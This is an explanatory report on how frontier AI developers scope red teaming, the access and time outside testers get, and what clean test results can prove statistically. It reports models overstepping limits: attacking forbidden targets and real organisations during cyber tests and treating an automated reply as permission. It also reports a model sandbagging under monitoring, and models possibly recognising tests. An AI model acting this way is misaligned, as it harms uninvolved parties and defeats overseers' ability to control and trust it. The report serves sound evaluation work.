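Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it adversarially to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. Outside review of that work mattered because a half-hearted attempt would have made the model look safer than it was. Experienced reviewers can notice if the training tasks were unsuitable, if the training stopped too early or if the model lacked a tool that a real attacker would have. But they cannot learn from reading about one attempt how much a better one would have achieved. OpenAI similarly calls its test results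 for Astra a lower bound, since further fine-tuning or different software around the model could bring out more capability. OpenAI can strengthen Astra's safeguards if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, but an underestimate for gpt-oss would be much harder to correct once the model is released.

Retraining may also become easier for people with little expertise. In one of OpenAI's tests, an AI agent has five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small open model's score on a benchmark, such as one for mathematics or programming. These tasks are harmless, but an agent that did them well could probably help someone retrain a model for a harmful purpose.

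Open weights make testing easier because outsiders can examine the model without anyone's permission. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, for example, lists work on GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities. A developer may therefore publish very little about a model that other people have studied closely. However, outsiders can only start after the release unless the developer gives them early access.

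The gpt-oss case is unusually good evidence about why scope differs, because OpenAI develops both open and closed models. Its money, staff and safety framework therefore cannot easily explain why it treated gpt-oss differently. OpenAI also tests "helpful-only" versions of its closed models, but with open weights it has to expect that some users will remove the safeguards.

### Legal duties and governments

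European and Californian rules now refer to safety frameworks, which gives companies a reason to write such frameworks and to test what the frameworks mention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 bases its risk evaluations on two documents, the company's scaling policy and a "Frontier Compliance Framework" published in December 2025. The word "Compliance" suggests that legal duties influenced the work, although Anthropic might have run the same tests anyway.

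Legal duties could also make companies more cautious about what they promise. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that commits to more tests takes on more risk. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed promises may create this liability, but regard it as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

Agreements with governments can bring in concerns that the developer might not have chosen to test, although a government tester's involvement does not by itself show who decided the scope. UK AISI built a new evaluation for Astra after AI models had attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulated world where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet,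 and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In other cases, the developer has supplied the test material. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the company provided the malicious requests UK AISI used against that model's safeguards.

### Money, staff and the release schedule

Some kinds of red teaming are very expensive. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated attacks on Astra took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a graphics processor used for AI, or about 23 years of continuous use of one processor. The estimate includes only the computing time for the model under attack, not for the models that wrote the attacks. A small developer could not afford this, but it could hire a few specialists or ask its staff to spend a week on jailbreaks.

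However, money poorly explains what companies promise. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company are among the richest businesses in the world, yet all four frameworks scored between 18% and 21%, lower than the framework of the much smaller G42. Writing a commitment costs little compared with training a model. If these companies have left things out of their frameworks, it is more likely because they disagree about what belongs there or do not want to be bound.

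Time limits are easier to document because testers mention them. UK AISI reported that limited time restricted the depth of its analysis of Astra. Apollo had the model for three days and cited the short period as one reason the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

A company can also change its schedules and staffing. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company was moving dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution and said that no incident had prompted it. A developer that cites lack of time for a narrow test may therefore be describing a real deadline that it set itself.

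### Fear of leaks

Developers have good reasons to keep some security work secret. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers but did not publish the products' names or the attack details, because some systems might still be unprotected. It also shares its biological attack scenarios with selected outsiders for feedback but does not make them public.

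Secrecy affects testing as well as publication. OpenAI's own red team could read Astra's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before answering, and the company's internal rules for its safeguards. The four private organisations had less information. The testing interface did give them feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, which is more than a customer would see and let them look for weak points systematically. OpenAI's staff would still find it easier to discover an attack that requires knowledge of the internal rules.

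Developers can give outsiders more access without sending them everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to a few members of an auditing team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. OpenAI has since begun a similar pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for secure work on site, conflicts of interest and publication. Fear of leaks can therefore explain why a company restricts access to certain information, but it explains less well why a company has no outside test of the subject at all.

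### Public relations

Companies also want to look responsible, and red teaming is one way to do so. This motive is hard to document, since a company is unlikely to write that it commissioned a test for the publicity. Stelling and colleagues warn that public scoring may encourage firms to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

The available examples have more than one plausible explanation. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI announced plans to hire red-teaming organisations while warning about its models' growing cyber abilities. The announcement may have reassured customers, but scores on one set of hacking challenges had also risen from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within months.

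In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then devised a test that gives a model extremely hard hacking problems with an easier but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never attacked it. OpenAI had obvious reasons both to show the public that its new model behaved better and to find out whether it did. It later expanded its discussion of the test's limitations, noting that Astra's result of zero does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

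### Why the causes are hard to separate

The public record supports some of these explanations better than others. There is direct evidence that danger thresholds and open weights matter, because OpenAI has described decisions that followed from them. Testers have confirmed that time was short. Companies' products visibly affect which subjects they choose, and secrecy clearly limits what they publish. There is less evidence that laws have changed the tests themselves, and the evidence that public relations affects scope is mostly circumstantial.

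Even the better-supported causes tend to occur together. A company with a very capable model is more likely to cross a danger threshold, attract government attention and have the money for large tests. It may also have millions of customers and a reputation to protect. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI dealt with the Hugging Face attack, concluded that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and prepared to release it. Any of these could have led it to add cyber tests, and outsiders cannot observe what it would have done if only one had happened.

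Much of the evidence that could explain why scope differs between developers is private. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant outsiders access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Readers see only the tests that took place and that the company agreed to describe. To understand why a company refused a test that a tester proposed, they would need to know whether it objected to the cost, the delay, the risk of a leak or the likely result.

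Comparisons within one company help identify causes because many of these factors stay the same. OpenAI, for example, treated gpt-oss differently from its closed models, and Astra differently from Luna. Comparing OpenAI with DeepSeek is much less useful for this because the two differ in almost every respect.

### A reasoned choice or a neglected one

A narrow scope can be sensible. OpenAI is retiring a test of protein design partly because some early versions of its models inferred that each question had only one correct answer from the name of a setting in the test software, which included the phrase "single_true". Deployers lose little from the test's removal, even though it shortens the list of tests.

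Readers can tell a reasoned omission from a neglected one only if they know whether the developer considered the missing test, why it decided against it and whether the reason fits the product. OpenAI explained one of its omissions for Luna more clearly than another. It skipped the Critical biology tests because Luna scored lower on the High tests, and readers can compare those scores. It also left Luna out of a test of whether models can control what they write in their chain of thought, explaining only that this was "in line with previous system cards". There may be a good technical reason for this, but precedent is not a technical reason, and readers cannot check whether anyone reconsidered the decision for the new model.

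A company's stated reason for excluding a risk can also be a bad one. Cohere's point about immature research might justify caution about measuring the danger of autonomous models precisely, but it does not show that the danger is small. A company could also respond to poor research by running its own exploratory tests. Most companies explain their exclusions even less than Cohere does, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had excluded a risk.

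A company that records its reasons for the scope it chose before testing, and states what would make it reconsider, cannot easily invent an excuse once someone finds a problem. Cohere, for example, could have named the kind of study that would change its mind. Stelling and colleagues observe that when companies revise their frameworks without listing and explaining the changes, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakened commitments.

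The strongest evidence would be the company's own dated threat models, budgets, and messages in which staff proposed tests and managers accepted or rejected them. An auditor with access to these could find out whether the company had considered a danger it left out or never discussed it. A deployer usually cannot see them, but it can ask when the developer last considered testing for a particular danger and why the developer decided not to.

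## How access, time and independence limit outside testers

A developer that invites outsiders to test a model for dangers still decides how much of the model they can reach, what information they get and how long they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate aspects of access, because a tester can have plenty of one and little of another. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, in which a tester can miss a capability the model has (a false negative) or overestimate one (a false positive).

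### Model access

With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the replies. The developer may also give them things customers don't get, such as a helpful-only version of the model, checkpoints from different stages of training, the model's chain of thought, or a way to turn off the classifiers. Grey-box access also lets testers see some of the model's internal workings and modify the model in limited ways, for instance by fine-tuning it on their own data. With white-box access, testers can see and alter everything that happens inside the model as it produces an answer, train it towards any goal, and examine the classifiers separately.

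Suppose a tester asks the public version of a model how to grow a dangerous bacterium, and a classifier blocks every reply. The safeguard worked, but a tester who concludes that the model doesn't know the answer may be reporting a false negative. Testing a helpful-only version with the classifiers off would help show whether it does. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that no prompt had brought out.

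Grey-box access also makes test results depend less on luck. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. A tester can add them up over a forbidden answer to calculate the chance that the model would produce exactly that text. If the chance is one in 10,000, a hundred ordinary attempts would almost certainly miss it. Log-probabilities can also expose a false positive, where a model seems expert but was guessing. For example, it might get three hard virology questions right in a row while giving each of the four options a probability of about 25%.

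Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate results, because researchers who manipulated models' internal states have found harmful behaviour that prompts alone missed. That evidence comes mainly from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the benefit for a model like Astra is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

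Outside testers have a particular reason to want deeper access to Astra. Black-box testers often read the chain of thought to judge whether a poor score reflects a real limit. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in a test without the monitors catching it. This does not show that Astra does so unprompted, but it makes the chain of thought a less reliable check against false negatives.

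### Model information

Two testers with identical access to a model can reach different conclusions if only one of them knows how the developer trained and deployed it. A tester who doesn't know that the finished product will be able to run code might test the model without this tool, see it fail at a hacking task and underestimate what customers will be able to do with it. A tester who doesn't know that the model has a hidden instruction to avoid chemistry might conclude that it knows little about the subject. Information about training also helps prevent false positives. A model that solves a set of difficult problems may have seen the solutions in training, and a tester with a description of the training data could check for this before reporting a worrying new ability.

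Developers can disclose very little to outside testers. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR could not tell from this whether OpenAI's own tests were any good. Charnock and colleagues count such assertions as minimal disclosure. At the other end of their scale, the developer shares full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts, so the tester can see whether a low score came from a real limit of the model or from a careless test.

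Apollo Research was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might partly reflect the model recognising that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues think full transcripts would help outsiders tell this apart from genuine good behaviour.

### Time

According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities because they have to rely on existing tests and simple prompting. They usually lack time to build a harness suited to the model or to repeat a test that broke. If an agent fails a task because its connection to a tool dropped and nobody has time to rerun it, the failure goes into the report as a false negative. A faulty scoring program that accepts wrong answers produces false positives, which go unnoticed until someone reads the transcripts.

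Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least that long.

Testers have had much less time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 (Charnock and colleagues give it as one week). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days with Astra and reduced the scope of its assessment, but then got only four. Apollo had three days with the same model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.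 These are only a few cases, and testers who had more time may have had less reason to mention it.

Short testing periods limit testers more as models take on longer tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours for Astra to complete one of UK AISI's hacking tests. SecureBio's four business days spanned six calendar days, enough time for three such runs in a row. Running many at once would produce more results, but the tester may not notice a fault in the set-up until two of the six days have passed.

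A longer testing period also has a drawback. The developer may keep changing the model during that time, so what the testers learn in 20 business days may apply to a version the developer won't release.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
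| Model access | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, checkpoints, chain of thought and the option to turn off classifiers | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, classifier responses, control over how the model picks words | Full view of the internal workings, fine-tuning towards any goal, full access to classifiers |
| Model information | Topics in the training data, hidden instructions and tools, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act |
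| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Large jumps where release depends on the results |

They match the levels to three standards in the EU Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their own interpretation, based on what companies had made public, and they acknowledge that others may dispute it.

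Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as giving testers "minimal time", but they require at least 20 business days in their table. None of the periods above is that long, so none reaches even AL1, although SecureBio had versions of Astra both with and without safeguards. A developer could truthfully advertise generous model access while giving testers a fifth of the minimum time.

Generous terms in one area only partly make up for tight limits in another. Log-probabilities let a tester with little time get reliable figures from fewer attempts, but someone with four days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports. A tester who has the whole training dataset but can only send prompts may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves.

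Definitions of the access labels already differ between papers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, borrow AL1 to AL3 but drop the time requirement. They also place hidden instructions and the raw chain of thought in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. If a system card mentions only "AL1 access", readers will need to ask whose definition the developer used.

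### Why the tested configuration matters

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs when UK AISI tested it in simulations with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. A supply-chain attack reaches victims through software they rely on.

A company that uses Astra cannot take 29.2% as the chance that the public product will do the same. The product includes the classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block this activity, and OpenAI also monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers' models use tools. UK AISI's figure does not show how often these protections would stop an attack. The institute considers simulation awareness its main limitation, meaning that Astra may have behaved differently after spotting signs that its surroundings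 were artificial. Clearer instructions also made attacks rare, though they did not stop them. (The institute's other published count for Astra, 60 of 499 runs, is lower, presumably because the instructions or the scoring differed.)

The test does show how much depends on the safeguards. Without the classifiers, safety tuning did not reliably keep Astra within the task. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which never completed such an attack. This usefully corrects OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra mostly respected restrictions better than Sol did.

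According to Help Net Security, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automatic message told it to use its own judgement. In some runs it treated this as approval, even though it had reasoned that a person probably hadn't written the message. This matters even to deployers with no interest in hacking. If the retailer's chatbot sends refund requests to an inbox that replies automatically, it could also mistake a reply for approval, and a cyber classifier is unlikely to prevent that.

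UK AISI also disabled safeguards for a test it published in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had built without planting a route for attackers, in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute regards this as evidence of the model's minimum capability. OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. These positions are compatible, because the institute was measuring the model's capability and OpenAI was describing its limits on public use.

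Other features of the setup made the attack easier. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and UK AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Concluding that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into any well-defended company would risk a false positive, and Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against that reading. But UK AISI also thought that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

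### Why developers restrict access

Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the complete weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Testers can also learn secrets without the weights. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from its log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues say a malicious tester could use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack, and an honest tester who works for several companies might accidentally pass on know-how. They consider leaks by testers unlikely.

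Outside testing also takes up staff time. Employees have to set up secure accounts, prepare documents, supervise the testers and answer their questions, often in the weeks before a release, when they are busiest.

The risk that a test can harm uninvolved people gave developers another reason for caution in 2026. During UK AISI's evaluation in July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Neither model involved was on sale to the public in the configuration the institute tested. CyberScoop reports that Irregular had also told OpenAI that models had gone beyond a test's intended boundaries. UK AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations and acknowledged that work remains.

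Developers now protect their most capable models even from their own employees. Once a model reaches the Critical cyber level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. It encrypted Astra's checkpoints, restricted internal use at first and paused work that did not comply. A company that takes these precautions with its own staff has reason to hesitate before giving outsiders a version without protections.

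Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI developers, to rate how far each kind of access could contribute to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. They rated sending prompts among the safest kinds of access, and the ability to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, as the most dangerous.

This seems to conflict with Charnock and colleagues, who include fine-tuning in AL2 and think companies could offer that level now without significant security risk. The disagreement depends largely on which copy of the model the tester changes. Tampering with the copy that serves customers could be disastrous. If the tester fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers, which the developer later deletes, the changes never reach customers. Until then, the developer has to prevent anyone from misusing that copy, since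 it may no longer refuse anything.

Hurel and colleagues also recommend isolating fine-tuning in this way. Their other remedies include secure enclaves (sealed computing environments where testers can examine a model without taking it away), login details that expire, and access limited to what each test requires. Contracts can require testers to destroy data afterwards and report dangerous discoveries within a set number of hours, and can protect good-faith researchers from liability. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that each test does not begin with a long negotiation.

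These measures address leaks better than they address staff time. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control on their list, so a company that says it is too busy to support outside testers would first have to do more work.

The evidence for the risks is modest. Google supported the RUSI project, and Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. They note that their examples may not come from outside testing, and several do not, such as the theft of login tokens from a chatbot used by salespeople. The LLaMA leak did follow from sharing a model with researchers, but testers who work through an API never receive the weights. The leak is a good reason to keep weights on the developer's servers, but it does little to justify refusing testers log-probabilities or a third week of testing.

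### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

A tester with excellent access and plenty of time might still soften a report to keep a client. Testers can guard against this by refusing payment. METR takes none from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products. Yet it disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies, because the companies could withdraw either.

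Control over who gets invited may therefore matter more than payment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. If an evaluator insists on 20 business days, the developer may invite somebody else.

Other business ties between evaluators and the company they assess can also limit their independence. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to provide embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the companies did not address the possible conflict of interest in their press releases, and Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment. This does not show that the evaluators will be lenient, but an unfavourable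 report could hurt sales in which their employer has an interest. Readers should know whether anything protects the evaluators from that pressure.

Control over publication could let a developer block a report or change it. OpenAI's assessors need its approval before they publish their reports. Its checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy are legitimate, since a tester can get a fact wrong or reveal an attack that still works. But a developer could also present a request to change a conclusion as a factual correction, and readers would never see the earlier draft. Testers can guard against this by stating what changes the developer requested and whether they agreed to them.

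No common standard governs what such reports include. AEF-1 helps because its adopters answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The public knows about the lost day with Astra from SecureBio's answers, as OpenAI's system card does not say how long SecureBio had for testing.

Independent assessors can still examine the wrong thing. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, warns that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An auditor with no conflict of interest could follow such a law carefully without making rejected job applicants any better off.

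Paid and invited testers have advantages over uninvited ones. They can find a danger while the developer still has time to fix it or cancel the release. Outsiders who wait for the public version must work around safeguards that may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent them from running enough trials. Skilled testers also need salaries, and if developers paid nothing, only organisations with other funding could take part.

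Invited testers do publish awkward findings. SecureBio disclosed its shortened schedule, and UK AISI reported that Astra carried out more unsanctioned attacks than its predecessors. The UK AISI example is weak evidence about the effect of payment, because UK AISI is a government body and does not depend on OpenAI's fees. Readers also cannot count the findings that testers left out. Still, a tester has little reason to be lenient because of a fee that the developer agrees in advance and pays whatever the result, and more reason to be lenient if it hopes to be invited back.

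Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR reports that no such laws exist, and that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them. The companies that signed a White House document in September 2026 pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the pledge is voluntary. The proposals CDT lists include a government body that would assess and approve models before release, and a single independent or semi-independent organisation that would do the testing. Either could stop developers from choosing their own testers. The new body would still need access to the model and time to test it, and developers would have the same reasons for wanting to limit both.

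## What a clean result and a found failure can establish

A failure that testers can reproduce proves that the system can fail in that way. A clean result means only that testers looked for a failure and found none. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. If the retailer's chatbot grants one undeserved refund, the retailer knows that a customer can talk it into doing so. The chatbot might also refuse a thousand undeserved requests and still grant the next one.

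A clean result is still useful, because it limits how often the failure can happen under the test's conditions.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose the chatbot fails on a proportion *p* of a certain kind of request. It then has a chance of 1 − *p* of handling one request correctly, and a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of handling *n* independent requests correctly. To find the 95% upper limit, we look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

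(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the limit is about 3/*n*.

Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have had no complications with an operation so far, or have read reports of none, when the sample is larger than 30 patients.

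AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.57%, or 5,700 failures in a million similar requests. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero.

If the retailer sends 1,000 prepared refund requests and the chatbot decides them all correctly, the limit is 0.3%. With 50,000 similar requests a year, that allows up to 150 wrong decisions. At £100 each, they would cost no more than £15,000. The retailer might accept that loss, but probably not the disclosure of 150 customers' addresses to strangers. It could not calculate these figures if the testers reported only that they "observed no harmful outputs" and left out the number of trials.

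### Whether the result should change anyone's mind

The 3/*n* rule identifies failure rates that a clean result makes unlikely. A deployer may also want to know how much the result should change its opinion of the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July, compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model is risky and produces harmful outputs at a certain rate. Under the other, it is acceptable and its rate is lower, usually half as high in her examples. She divides the probability of a clean result from the risky model by the probability of a clean result from the acceptable one:

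likelihood ratio = [(1 − risky rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means a clean result is equally likely whether or not the model is acceptable, so it should not change anyone's view. The closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger a clean result is as evidence that the model is acceptable.

If the risky model produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable model on 0.05%, the risky model would get through 520 prompts without a harmful output 59.4% of the time and the acceptable model 77.1% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A clean result would therefore lower a 50% prior probability that the model is risky to only about 43.5%.

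The same 520 prompts are much more informative when the risky model fails on 1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.5%. The risky model would then pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the acceptable one, so a clean result lowers the probability that the model is risky from 50% to about 7%.

Kaur writes that a clean result at this higher rate outweighs a single observed failure. This is easy to misread, because both results favour the acceptable model, the clean one more strongly. In 520 prompts, a model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should produce two or three. A single failure is fewer than either model would usually produce, so it still favours the acceptable model and lowers the probability of risk to about 13%.

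At the lower pair of rates, one failure does suggest that the model is risky, raising the probability from 50% to about 61%. A clean result would change it less. For a test of 520 prompts, the two results change the probability by the same amount when the risky rate is about 0.13%.

### How many trials a test needs

Kaur's formula also gives the number of trials required for a clean result to reach a chosen strength. The table assumes the acceptable rate is half the risky rate.

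| What a clean result should do | Risky rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Leave a risky model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

Which row to use depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A regulator might consider releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. If it starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, it should want a clean result to cut those odds by a factor of 100.

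The number of trials needed grows quickly as harm becomes rarer, and at some point nobody can run enough. Kaur puts the practical maximum at 100,000. With that many, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the risky rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. She concludes that testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such harms and rely on other kinds of evidence. She does not claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is this rare, because nobody has reliable figures.

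She assumed this maximum, and a wealthy developer might manage ten times as many trials. The limit would then fall to about one in 720,000. At that rate, a chatbot that received ten million relevant requests a day could still fail about 14 times a day.

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from the laboratory of APIsec, a security company. She acknowledges that the underlying bound dates from 1983 and that the mathematics is elementary, so readers can check most of her figures with a calculator. They have less reason to trust her choice of harm rates, because developers publish little data for estimating them.

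### Why a high success rate can mean little

Kaur's limit applies to tests with a fixed list of prompts. Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer attempts, but only if their method works much better on risky systems than on acceptable ones.

A tester's routine might get an undeserved refund from 90% of badly configured chatbots and 10% of well-configured ones. If it fails on the retailer's chatbot, the odds that the chatbot is badly configured fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at a risky rate of 0.1%.

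Another tester's routine works on 90% of badly configured chatbots, but also on 85% of well-configured ones. Five separate failures of this routine would lower the odds by a factor of less than eight. If it worked on 90% of both kinds, its failures would provide no evidence at all, however many there were. A report that gave only the success rate on bad chatbots would show 90% in every case. (These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.)

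Testers can exaggerate their evidence by counting messages instead of campaigns. If an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting again, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

To find out how often a method catches risky models, testers can try it on a model they know has the weakness. CSET suggests testing an unguarded version of a model alongside the guarded one, which could serve this purpose. It is harder to find out how often the method succeeds against acceptable models, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable, which is what the test is meant to determine.

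### Eight test suites

Kaur applied her calculations to eight widely used suites. Her audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite, along with harm rates that she assumes. Five of the suites illustrate the range:

| Suite | Prompts | Upper limit after a clean result | Chance that a 1% failure rate goes unnoticed | Chance that a 0.1% failure rate goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
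| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | Under 0.1% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing. None is large enough for that to hold at a harm rate of 0.1%.

Detecting an improvement takes more prompts than putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has cut the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, they would detect the improvement only 22.6% of the time.

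This does not rank the suites by quality, and they do not all measure the same thing. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. A perfect SafetyBench score would let us put an upper limit on how often the model answers such questions wrongly, but not on how often it helps a criminal.

### When trials are not independent

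All these calculations assume that each trial provides new information. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the rest.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25 and ρ were 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

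Repeated answers to the same prompt can cause a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response that the scorers judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

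A model can answer the same question differently each time, so collecting only one response can miss harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put StrongREJECT's 313 harmful questions to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable reply to each question, 1.6% of the questions produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies per question, 74.0% of the questions had produced at least one.

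Another model judged the replies, so some of those it flagged may have been harmless. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to about 63% of the questions even if every reply were harmless. But errors probably don't explain most of the result, since the same judge flagged replies to only 17.9% of the questions when a different model, Olmo-3-7B, was tested.

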